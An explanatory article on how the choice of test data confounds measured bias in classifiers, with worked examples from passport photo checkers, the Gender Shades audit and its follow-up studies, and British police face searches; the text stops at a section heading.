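# Confounding in bias audits: how the choice of test data changes the bias measured in a deployed classifier

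## How the test data enter a measurement of bias

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to predict which loan applicants will repay, hospitals to pick out suspicious X-rays, and passport offices to reject unusable photographs. A bias audit runs a classifier on a collection of cases and compares its errors or decisions between groups of people, usually defined by race, sex or age. Researchers also call this a disaggregated evaluation. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, prefer the longer name because an audit in other industries is an official examination that covers procedures and documents as well as outputs.

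Splitting results by group can reveal errors that overall accuracy hides. If a test set has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, a system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong is still 90% accurate overall. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a similar breakdown of clinical trial results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested commercial face recognition for decades, published a breakdown of its results by sex, age, and race or country of birth in 2019.

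The audit set is the cases on which an auditor runs the classifier, with any labels attached to them. The deployment population is the cases the system receives in actual use, in the proportions in which they arrive. The two often differ, because outside auditors rarely have access to a working system's records and instead reuse an existing dataset or gather pictures from websites. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a shop that counts customers with a wall-mounted camera. Well-lit photographs of people facing the lens would be a poor guide to how that system performs in the shop. Such differences can create, hide or reverse a measured gap between groups, even when the classifier stays the same.

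### Scores, thresholds and four error metrics

Most classifiers compute a score for each case and mark the case positive if the score reaches a threshold. "Positive" refers to whatever the system is designed to detect, whether good or bad. Comparing these decisions with the true labels gives a table of four counts called the confusion matrix.

| | Marked positive | Marked negative |
|---|---|---|
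| Truly positive | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Truly negative | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

Auditors build many metrics from these counts. Four of them matter most here:

- The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier marks positive.
- The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of truly positive cases that it marks positive.
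- The false positive share, FP / (TP + FP + FN + TN), counts wrongly flagged cases as a share of everyone in the group.
- The false discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP), is the share of flagged cases that the classifier flagged wrongly.

Two audits can disagree solely because their error measures have different denominators. The false positive rate divides false positives by all truly negative cases, the false discovery rate divides them by all flagged cases, and the false positive share divides them by all cases. Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 80% in two groups of 1,000 people each. Prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive, is 50% in group A and 10% in group B. In A, the classifier flags 400 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so the false discovery rate is 11% and the false positive share is 5%. In B, it flags 80 correctly and 90 wrongly,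 so the false discovery rate is 53% and the false positive share is 9%. For the same people and decisions, an auditor who compares false positive rates finds no gap between the groups, while one who compares false discovery rates finds a gap of 42 points.

The measured bias also depends on the decision threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in the NIST study *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that nearly all working biometric systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. Most academic studies instead fix the false positive rate and compare false negatives, which hides any difference between groups in false positives. An audit of a deployed system has to report both false positives and false negatives at the threshold the system uses.

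### One classifier, many gaps

Let f stand for the classifier together with its threshold, and P for the distribution of cases, meaning which cases occur, in which group, with which true labels, and how often. With X for the input and Y for the true label (1 if positive, 0 if negative), the group gap in false positive rates is

G(f, P) = Pr( f(X) = 1 | group B, Y = 0 ) − Pr( f(X) = 1 | group A, Y = 0 ),

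where both probabilities come from P. Putting Y = 1 in place of Y = 0 gives the gap in true positive rates. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, use the same definition, and add that a frozen classifier's rates can still vary as the population changes. For a related measure, which compares how often each group receives a positive decision, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) likewise treats the result as a function of the model and the data distribution jointly. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, put it in a line: "Algorithmic bias measurements are test set dependent."

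The formula gives a signed gap, which is positive when group B has the higher false positive rate and negative when group A does. Many audits report only the absolute size, which hides the direction and inflates small gaps because chance differences no longer cancel out. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, a classifier has a rate of exactly 50% in both groups, but the absolute gap measured on 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other still averages about 2 points.

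How P gets into the gap becomes visible once the cases fall into kinds, such as clear and poor photographs. A group's false positive rate is the average of its rates on each kind of case, weighted by how common that kind is among the group's truly negative cases:

rate(g) = Σₖ share(k in g) × rate(k in g).

The rates inside the sum describe how the classifier handles each kind of case in each group. The shares come entirely from the data.

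In this example, an automatic checker for passport photographs flags 5% of clear photographs and 20% of poor ones in both group A and group B. Every photograph is acceptable, so every flag is a false positive. If 10% of group A's photographs are poor, its false positive rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If half of group B's are poor, its rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The other rows differ only in the shares of poor photographs.

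| Poor photos in A | Poor photos in B | Rate in A | Rate in B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 6.5% | 12.5% | 6 points |
| 30% | 30% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 40% | 20% | 11% | 8% | −3 points |

The same checker therefore looks biased against B, unbiased, or biased against A, depending on the test data. Each figure in the last column is a crude gap, meaning one computed without adjustment. The gap equals the difference between the groups' shares of poor photographs times the 15 points by which a poor photograph raises the error rate, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Photo quality is a confounder here, meaning that it affects the classifier's errors and is distributed differently in the groups being compared.

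Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem. Kenah (2024), in *Rothman diagrams*, works through a well-known example from a survey of 1,314 women in Newcastle, whose survival researchers checked 20 years later. Of the smokers, 23.9% had died, compared with 31.4% of the nonsmokers, but the nonsmokers were older. Among women under 65 at the start, 18% of the smokers and 12% of the nonsmokers died, and among the older women about 86% died in both groups. Giving both groups the age distribution of the whole sample, which is called standardisation, reverses the result, with adjusted mortality of 30.6% for smokers and 25.6% for nonsmokers. In an audit, standardisation yields an adjusted gap, which is the gap between groups after named characteristics have the same distribution in both.

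Kenah also calculates how much confounding could have changed the result. With the death rates in each age band fixed, different mixes of ages could have produced any difference from 67 points in the smokers' favour to 74 points against them. For the photo checker, the corresponding range is −15 to +15 points. When the kinds of case differ this much in difficulty, we can learn little about the classifier from a crude gap alone.

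### When poor conditions hurt one group more

So far the checker has treated photographs of equal quality the same way in both groups. Suppose it now wrongly flags 30% of group B's poor photographs, while the other three rates stay the same. Suppose also that both groups have the same share q of poor photographs, so that nothing confounds the comparison. The rate of wrong flags is then 5 + 15q percent for A and 5 + 25q percent for B, a gap of 10q percentage points. The gap is 1 point when 10% of the photographs are poor and 5 points when 50% are.

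Photo quality here is an effect modifier, meaning that it changes the size of the gap between groups even when both groups have the same mix of good and poor photos. Barocas and colleagues describe a real case in which poor lighting degrades face detection more for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. An auditor who tests only in good light will miss this disparity, however carefully the groups are matched.

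Whether a variable counts as an effect modifier also depends on whether the groups' error rates are compared as a ratio or as a difference. If a checker errs twice as often on group B's photographs as on group A's, whether the photographs are clear or poor, the ratio is constant. The difference in percentage points grows as the photographs get worse and errors become more common, so photograph quality is an effect modifier only when the rates are compared as a difference.

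Confounding and effect modification usually occur together, and when they do, no single number gives how much of a gap is due to the model. If B's rate on poor photographs stays at 30% and the mix is again the first one, with 10% poor in A and 50% in B, the crude gap is 11 points. The adjusted gap is 1 point if both groups are given A's mix and 5 points if both are given B's. Both adjusted figures are correct, each for a different mix of photographs, so an adjusted gap means little unless the auditor names the mix. The choice of mix also matters in the Newcastle data, though less. The adjusted difference in deaths is about 5.6 points with the smokers' mix of ages and 4.6 with the nonsmokers'.

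A face recognition system computes a similarity score for two photographs. It makes a false negative when two pictures of one person score below the threshold, and a false positive when pictures of two people score above it. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports that, in photographs taken under conditions typical of mugshots and identity cards, African Americans more often had under-exposed images and Caucasians more often had over-exposed ones. Two pictures that are both too dark or both too bright receive higher similarity scores. Exposure therefore meets both conditions for a confounder, since it differs between the groups and affects the scores.

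In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) matched images of Caucasian and African American women on brightness and measured the distance between the two groups' distributions of similarity scores for same-person pairs. Matching median brightness cut that distance by up to 46.8%, and matching the whole distribution of pixel values cut it by up to 57.6%. Brightness therefore accounted for a good deal of the difference, but more than 40% remained even after the best adjustment. The gap in errors at a particular threshold could shrink by more or less than the distance between scores.

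Measured bias can depend on the camera as well as the light. In slides on work at the Maryland Test Facility, Sirotin (2021) summarised a test of one matching program with 11 image-capture systems. The lightness of the face in the picture predicted same-person scores better than race did, and the strength of this effect varied with the capture system. When image quality and demographics vary together, an auditor with results from a single system cannot tell a biased algorithm from a difference in image quality.

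NIST found something close to the reversal in the photo example. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images from four US government collections. On domestic mugshots, false negative rates were higher for Asian and American Indian people and lowest for Black and white people. On border-crossing photographs, which fall short of the usual quality standards, false negative rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The NIST team attributed the difference to image quality. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image quality, because the two collections contained different people and the mugshots were labeled by race, while the border photographs were labeled only by country of birth. Barocas and colleagues mention another possible explanation from the same NIST report, that the higher false negative rate for Asian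 faces may reflect the time between the two photographs in each pair.

Image quality explains only part of these results. NIST's running summary, *FRTE Demographics*, attributes false negatives largely to photographic problems, such as underexposure of dark skin or a camera set at the wrong height for very tall people. But false positive rates differ between groups even in high-quality portraits, and in the 2019 study they differed by a factor of up to 100 between countries of birth.

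### Four ways in which two sets of cases can differ

Two populations can differ in many characteristics besides photo quality, and researchers classify these differences by what changes and what stays fixed. Two applications of this approach matter for an audit. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, apply it to differences between the data used to develop a model and the data the model receives in a clinic. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, apply much the same scheme to differences between two groups of people within one dataset.

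Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. For example, a photo checker tested on studio portraits starts to receive phone pictures taken in dim kitchens, but the rule for an acceptable photo stays the same. All four error metrics can change, because the new mix may contain more of the cases the classifier handles badly.

Under prevalence shift, also called label shift, the share of positives differs between two populations, but the positives in one resemble the positives in the other, and so do the negatives. For example, more people have flu in January than in July, but a person with flu coughs in much the same way in either month. If a fixed classifier uses only the symptoms, its true and false positive rates stay the same under this shift. Its false positive share and false discovery rate change, as they did in the example of the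 two groups with 500 and 100 truly positive people.

Annotation shift means that the same case would receive a different label in the two populations, as when two teachers mark the same essay and only one fails it. Castro and colleagues mention health centres that use different grading scales, or that have senior radiologists in one place and trainees in another. Annotation shift changes the measured errors even if the classifier's output stays the same, because a labeller who marks more cases as positive turns some false positives into true positives. If one labeller handled group A and another handled group B, a gap could appear between the groups solely because the labellers differ. Castro and colleagues see no general remedy except recalibrating the labels or relabelling some cases.

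Selection determines which cases enter a dataset. Doctors send a mole for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so a collection of moles with laboratory diagnoses leaves out nearly all the harmless-looking ones. In the first three kinds of shift, the populations or the labelling differ, whereas in selection the cases come from the right population but a filter distorts the sample. A filter that depends only on the input acts like covariate shift, and one that depends only on the label acts like prevalence shift.

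A filter that depends on two variables is worse than one that depends on only one of them, because it can create an association between them that doesn't exist in the unfiltered population. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from dentistry. Heavy plaque and a faulty immune response both cause gum disease. Even if the two are unrelated in the general public, gum disease patients with clean teeth will tend to have the faulty immune response, because something other than plaque must have caused their disease. An audit set drawn only from people selected by an earlier decision can contain the same kind of association.

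### Three errors with different remedies

The most familiar error is confounding between groups inside one audit set. The auditor compares A's clear photographs with B's poor ones and attributes the 6-point difference to how the checker treats B. The auditor can avoid this error by matching the groups, standardising, or building test cases that differ in only one respect. Balakrishnan and colleagues favour the last method. They call an audit experimental when the investigator changes one attribute, such as skin tone, and holds the rest fixed, and observational when it samples pictures as they occur in the world.

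Another error arises from comparing two models that were tested on different data. Suppose a vendor's old checker has a gap of 6 points on photographs with the first mix, and its successor has a gap of zero on a new collection with 30% poor photographs in each group. The two programs could be identical, and the whole improvement could come from the photographs. Ceross and Zhu avoid this by running both models on the same fresh labelled cases. Even then, they find that absolute gaps can mislead. In one of their examples, an update widens the true gap by 5 points, but the expected estimate of the increase is only about 3 points, because sampling noise inflates the old model's gap, which is truly zero, more than the new model's larger one. They also warn that an absolute gap can narrow because results got worse for the better-served group. A shared test set also doesn't remove confounding between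 groups, which then affects the measurements of both models.

The last error is to assume that a result holds for another population. It may not, even if the audit set contains no confounding and the result is correct for that set. When 10% of the photographs in both groups are poor, the second checker has a gap of 1 point. If 50% are poor in the deployed system, the gap is 5 points, and matching A and B more carefully in the audit would not have revealed it. Clinical researchers call this problem transportability, for example whether an effect estimated in a specialist clinic also holds in the general population. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider predictions from one observational test set to another target population "hit-or-miss". Ceross and Zhu cite work by Simson and colleagues in which changing the evaluation subset altered the fairness score while every prediction stayed the same.

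The same objection applies to a pass mark for bias. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) deals with decisions about people in places, such as neighbourhoods. Its "threshold" is the largest disparity that a regulator will accept. Location tracks protected status more closely in some cities than in others, so even a fair system produces a different disparity in each. A fixed limit would be too strict in some places and too lenient in others. The paper calls using a limit borrowed from elsewhere "an audit operating under distribution shift", which the auditor must justify. Its argument concerns spatial data, but any limit on a crude gap has the same problem when the mix of cases varies between sites.

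### The gap people experience and the gap that remains after adjustment

A gap caused by poor photographs is still real. Suppose the first row of the table describes a checker in daily use. Out of every 1,000 acceptable photographs from each group, it rejects 65 from group A and 125 from group B. The extra 60 people in group B have to take another picture or argue with the office, and they lose that time whatever the cause of the gap.

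According to the BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*, a freedom-of-information response showed that the British Home Office had tested its passport photo checker with people from a wide range of ethnic groups. The tests found that people with very light or very dark skin had difficulty providing an acceptable photograph. The department launched the service anyway, saying that overall performance was good enough and that users could override the check. Applicants face the same obstacle whether the photographs or the software caused it, but the response alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

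The crude gap in the deployment population, or deployment gap, measures how unequal the errors are among the people the system serves, so it is the figure for deciding whether the service treats them acceptably. Grother and colleagues accordingly advise owners of face recognition systems to test their own algorithm on their own operational images. An adjusted gap measures how unequal the errors would be if both groups had the same mix of some named characteristic, which helps with diagnosis. For example, Balakrishnan and colleagues ask whether engineers who see high error rates for dark-skinned women should add more such women to the training data. If the adjusted gap is near zero at every plausible mix of photographs, better lighting instructions would probably help more than adding them.

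Barocas and colleagues describe three ways of handling additional factors. An auditor can make the audit set resemble the population of interest, which measures the gap in deployment but leaves its causes unclear. An auditor can also hold a factor constant, for example by testing only clear photographs. This keeps differences in that factor from affecting the comparison between groups, but the second checker would show no gap on such a test, despite its 30% error rate on B's poor photographs. The most informative choice is to test across a range of conditions and report each group's results in each, because readers can then calculate the gap for any mix of conditions. This choice also needs the most data, and the auditor has to know which conditions matter.

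A zero adjusted gap does not rule out the model as a cause of the deployment gap, either. In the original example, the checker treated both groups' photographs identically, and the deployment gap was 6 points. Suppose engineers improve the software so that it wrongly flags 10% of poor photographs instead of 20%. The rates fall to 5.5% in A and 7.5% in B, and the deployment gap shrinks to 2 points, even though the photographs are the same. The checker's weakness on poor photographs was therefore part of the cause, and it affected B more because B had more of them. Pfohl and colleagues warn more generally that when group differences in some characteristic "explain" a performance gap in their statistical sense, the explanation may hold for a badly fitted model just as well as for the best possible one.

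Auditors also have to decide which characteristics to adjust for. Clinical researchers reserve the word confounder for a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, and Kenah's standardisation assumes that the exposure does not affect the characteristic being adjusted for. That assumption often fails in audits. If a booth's camera under-exposes dark skin, skin colour helps to cause the poor photograph, which in turn leads to errors. Bashir and colleagues would call photo quality a mediator in this case, and adjusting for it removes part of what the auditor may have set out to measure. Barocas and colleagues make a similar point about a face recognition system that fails on hairstyles more common in one gender. They think it is reasonable to call the result a gender disparity, but they would still want the auditor to record hairstyle, because otherwise nobody will find out why the system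 fails.

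## Commercial gender classifiers and the photographs used to test them

Researchers have argued for years about whether hairstyle or skin colour caused the errors found in *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of commercial face software. The audit tested gender classifiers, which label the person in a photograph as male or female. Companies sold these classifiers as online services that returned a label for each picture a customer sent. Face recognition, which compares pairs of photographs, is a separate task.

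Before the test, Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing collections of faces: IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, and Adience, a gender classification benchmark with about 2,200 people whose pictures were clear enough to rate. They rated one picture of each person on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin. Counting the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker, they found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin.

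"Gender Shades" introduced its own audit set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, made from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). Women held a large share of the seats in these countries, and most people in the two regions fall towards opposite ends of the skin-type scale. A dermatologist gave the final skin ratings. The gender labels were based on names, titles and appearance, so they record how others perceive a person's gender.

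In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that each service misclassified.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
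| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. These error rates only make sense as the share of each group's members who were misclassified, because the paper's other columns don't add up otherwise. The paper defines them instead as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them false discovery rates. The Face++ row probably also contains a mistake. Its four rates average 9.2% over the benchmark instead of 10.0%, and an error rate of nearly 10% for lighter-skinned women would fit the paper's totals better than 6.0%.

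### How a small group disappears in an overall score

Darker-skinned women make up such a small share of IJB-A and Adience that errors on them have little effect on an overall accuracy score. The next table gives the make-up of the three collections in percent. Its last two columns show the result of applying Microsoft's and IBM's error rates from 2017 to each collection's mix of people.

| Collection | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Microsoft error | IBM error |
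|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 30.3 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| Adience | 7.4 | 6.4 | 44.6 | 41.6 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| IJB-A | 4.4 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 59.4 | 2.2 | 5.1 |

The figures for Adience and IJB-A are calculations, and actual tests would probably show more errors because pictures in those collections vary more in pose and lighting. The calculation isolates the effect of the demographic mix, which alone raises the accuracy of Microsoft's service from 93.7% to 97.8%. Darker-skinned women make up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so the service's 20.8% error rate on them adds just 0.9 points to its overall error rate. Eliminating all of those errors would have raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 98.7%, a difference that a customer comparing products might not notice.

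Splitting the IJB-A results by group would not have helped much, because only 22 of the 500 people in the dataset (4.4%) are darker-skinned women. If a classifier got 5 of the 22 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from about 10% to 43%. The parliamentary benchmark has about 270 darker-skinned women.

### The companies' replies and the dispute with Amazon

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them the following February. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The difference in error rate between the best-served and worst-served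 groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

The pictures were the same in both rounds, so the improvement must have come from the software. The researchers had not given the benchmark to any company, which made it harder to tune a product to the test. Tuning was still possible, because parliaments publish these portraits on their websites, and IBM researchers had collected nearly the same set in January 2018.

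The second round also covered two companies that the first had left out. Amazon's service, Rekognition, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the one from Kairos misclassified 22.5%. For lighter-skinned women Amazon's error rate was 7%, and for lighter-skinned men it was zero, according to Campus Safety's *Is Amazon's Face-Detection Service Racially Biased?*

Amazon called the research misleading and disputed the choice of task, software version and threshold. Matt Wood, its general manager of AI, said that nobody could infer the accuracy of facial recognition from a test of facial analysis, Amazon's term for tasks such as labelling gender. He was right that the two tasks produce different errors, and face matching has its own thresholds. The auditors had also given grounds for the objection by writing about "commercial facial recognition products". But Amazon also sold facial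 analysis, and the error rates for that product remain valid.

Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* reports Amazon's complaint that the auditors had used an "outdated version" of the software, which the company said it had significantly improved in November 2018. The auditors ran their test in August, so it measured the version customers could buy then. Amazon also told VentureBeat that its internal tests of an updated version showed "no difference" in accuracy between ethnicities. Amazon did not have the auditors' benchmark, so its tests used different pictures as well as different software. Its result therefore can't show that the update closed the gap.

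Amazon had a stronger objection, that the paper did not state how confident Rekognition had to be before an answer counted. *Note to Press* (2019), from the US technology think tank ITIF, likewise argued that ignoring confidence levels overstated the problem. Discarding low-confidence answers usually reduces errors, but it also leaves some people unclassified, and they may mostly belong to one group. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were near 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A strict cut-off would have left more of these women unclassified, so an audit that uses one should report unclassified cases by group as well as errors.

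### What else differs between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people in the portraits

None of this explains why the services misclassified darker-skinned women more often. In the parliamentary benchmark, 86% of the people in the African portraits have darker skin, compared with 3% in the European ones. Comparing skin types is therefore almost the same as comparing two continents, with different photographers and conventions for hair and make-up. The European pictures tend to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Pose and lighting vary most in the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal, while the Swedish ones have a shadow across the face. Any of these characteristics could be a confounder.

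Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether differences between the photo sources explained the gap by looking at South Africa alone, where one parliament had consistent portraits of both darker-skinned and lighter-skinned members. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 33.1% for IBM and 36.0% for Face++, and no service misclassified any lighter-skinned women. The group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Country of origin is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The check did not control for hair, make-up or facial structure, and Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin alone might not be responsible.

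Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested the effect of skin colour by altering it in photographs. The team, based at IBM, used its own close copy of the benchmark, with 1,204 portraits. Light and dark skin in these pictures differed almost entirely in brightness, so the researchers could change a person's apparent skin type by adjusting brightness alone. Their simple method shifted a picture's brightness by a constant. A slower method matched the brightness to a target distribution and produced more natural-looking faces. They ran the original and altered pictures through the August 2018 version of IBM's service, which returned a score from 0 for female to 1 for male.

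Lightening the skin in the photographs changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 87% of the darker-skinned women with the simple method and 77% with the slower, more natural one. Of 212 darker-skinned women, the service classified 5 correctly only after lightening with the simple method, and 9 only after lightening with the slower one. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter-skinned women caused no new errors with the simple method and 2 with the slower one. The team concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

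That description is fair for the average score but slightly understates the change in errors. The service initially misclassified only about 35 of the 212 women, so lightening corrected roughly one error in seven with the simple method and one in four with the better one. The better method also produced a small but statistically significant shift in the average score towards female. Nearly all the women, including those the service labelled as men, had scores close to 0 or 1, so a confidence threshold would have removed few of these errors.

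Hair length looked like a stronger candidate. The service correctly classified 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 99.5% and 90%. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72%, against 46% of the lighter-skinned women), which makes hair length a confounder in this collection.

Most of the gap in error rates between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women remains after standardising the two groups for hair length. The figures imply a crude gap of about 15 percentage points. If both groups had the lighter-skinned women's mix of hair lengths, the gap would be 11 points, and with the darker-skinned women's mix it would be 13. These figures are approximate, since the paper's totals for the two groups give a crude gap of 16 points.

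Muthukumar and colleagues then cropped the hair out of the pictures. IBM's service could not work from such tight crops, so the team trained substitute classifiers. One correctly classified 66% of darker-skinned women and 81% of lighter-skinned women, and a more accurate one had a similar gap. Hair is therefore not necessary for the disparity, though the commercial service may still have relied on it. The team suspected facial structure and make-up instead, because a method that finds which parts of a picture are enough to produce a label highlighted women's lips, eyes and cheeks. They did not test this idea by altering those features.

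### Synthetic faces that differ in chosen respects

Balakrishnan and colleagues, who all had positions at Amazon's cloud division, generated their test faces with StyleGAN2, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. People rated 5,000 of its faces for skin colour, hair length, age and other attributes, and the researchers used the ratings to work out which changes to the numbers altered each attribute. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers reduced such side effects by making each attribute's direction of change perpendicular to those of the others.

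The researchers then turned each face into a set of eight pictures, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 of these sets. Because the generator did not always produce what the researchers intended, they had people rate every picture and used the ratings as the true labels. After they removed pictures of children and teenagers, obvious fakes and ambiguous cases, 5,335 of the 8,000 pictures remained.

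Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two classifiers of their own, one trained on celebrity photographs and one on a more balanced collection. On a copy of the parliamentary benchmark, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial services had. On the synthetic faces, the classifiers made more errors on women than on men and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones, but changing skin tone had no consistent effect. In a regression on all the rated attributes, facial hair, make-up and age also had large effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. The researchers concluded that the benchmark had made a bias about hair length look like a bias against dark-skinned women. They argued that engineers should add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data.

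Both studies find that skin tone matters little, but they differ on the effect of hair and on how many light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that almost none do, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues put the share at 46% in their copy of the benchmark. The two groups presumably drew the line between short and long hair in different places, and an adjustment for hair length depends on where that line falls.

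Neither study shows that gender classifiers work equally well for women of African descent. Changing the colour of a face leaves most of its structure unchanged. If the classifiers fail because they were trained mainly on European faces, or on celebrities in heavy make-up, both experiments could find no effect of skin tone even though the classifiers still mislabelled real African women. The synthetic faces could also hide a gap because the generator tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female, and the earrings may have helped the classifiers label those faces correctly. The raters had not recorded earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them.

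A broader objection to synthetic faces is that they resemble no deployment population. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider their measurements valid for any population because they regard them as "a property of the algorithm and not of the population". But their own results show that age is an effect modifier for the gap between men and women, so the measured gap depends on the mix of faces, which they set by using a grid of attributes and then removing a third of the pictures. The generator also favoured Caucasian-looking faces, and the team could not tell which kinds of face it was unable to produce. The parliamentary portraits have a similar weakness, because they are official photographs of middle-aged politicians and most services receive a wider range of pictures. Neither collection can be used to measure the gap in a particular customer's deployment.

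Racial gaps can persist even when the test uses matched synthetic faces. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the method to face matching, with 48,000 pairs of synthetic pictures and 555,000 human judgements. Three publicly available models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on Caucasian ones. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) instead pairs real photographs with altered versions. The two test sets it introduces are small, with 230 and 144 pairs.

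### Consent-based photographs with detailed labels

Another way to separate these factors is to photograph many kinds of people in many settings and record the conditions. Sony released such a collection, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in 2025. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), it has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people who agreed to take part and were paid. The participants reported their own age, ancestry and pronouns. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, the project's leader, says the team chose pronouns over sex or gender identity because people more often disclose pronouns publicly.

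Many of the other labels cover the confounders in the parliamentary portraits. Participants described their hairstyle, facial hair, pose and lighting, and annotators marked the angle of the head and the distance from the camera. The camera model and exposure settings come from the image file. The dataset also records natural skin tone separately from apparent skin tone at the time of the picture, which could help an auditor distinguish a dark-skinned person from a badly lit one. The main participants appear in about six pictures each, so an auditor can sometimes compare the same person under different conditions.

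FHIBE also has limits as an audit set. Sony aimed for equal numbers in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but younger people and those of African or Asian ancestry were overrepresented. Even an equal split would give only about 40 people per combination, and dividing them again by hairstyle and lighting would leave very few in each group. Participants had to be adults and pass an English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part.

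*FHIBE*, a post by Sony's researchers on their first results, reports that models for tasks such as detecting faces and estimating poses tended to work better on younger people and those with lighter skin, although the pattern varied by model and task. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, misgendered people based on hairstyle and presentation. This supports Balakrishnan and colleagues' finding about hair, this time with real photographs and self-reported pronouns, but CLIP is a different kind of model from the services in the 2017 audit.

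## Police face searches in Britain

Unlike a gender classifier, a police face search compares one face with thousands or millions of others, so its error rate depends on the database as well as on the photograph and the software.

### From a probe image to a list of candidates

A search starts with a probe image, a photograph of somebody the police want to identify. British police take probes from CCTV, mobile phones and social media, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The software extracts features from the face and compares them with those of each reference image, a photograph of a known person. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The software ranks the references by score, drops any below the threshold if the police have set one, and returns the rest as a list of candidates, up to a maximum number. An operator checks the list and passes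 any match to the investigating officers.

This is a retrospective search, which the police run after an event. In live facial recognition, the probes are the faces of passers-by in a video feed and the references form a watchlist of people the police are looking for. A score above the threshold triggers an alert.

If the person in the probe has no picture in the database, every candidate is the wrong person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of such searches that return at least one candidate anyway:

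FPIR(N, T) = searches for absent people that return a candidate scoring above T / all searches for absent people,

where N is the number of reference images and T is the threshold. With no threshold, every search returns somebody, and the rate is 100% for every group.

Raising the threshold removes false candidates, along with some correct ones. Enlarging the database makes false candidates more likely because each probe is compared with more strangers. If each comparison with a stranger has a small probability p of wrongly exceeding the threshold, and comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false candidate among N strangers is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is close to N × p while N × p is small, so doubling the database roughly doubles the chance. The make-up of the database matters because most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. A search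 for an Asian man is more likely to return a false candidate if the database contains many Asian men. The quality of the probe also affects the scores.

### The 2023 test of live recognition

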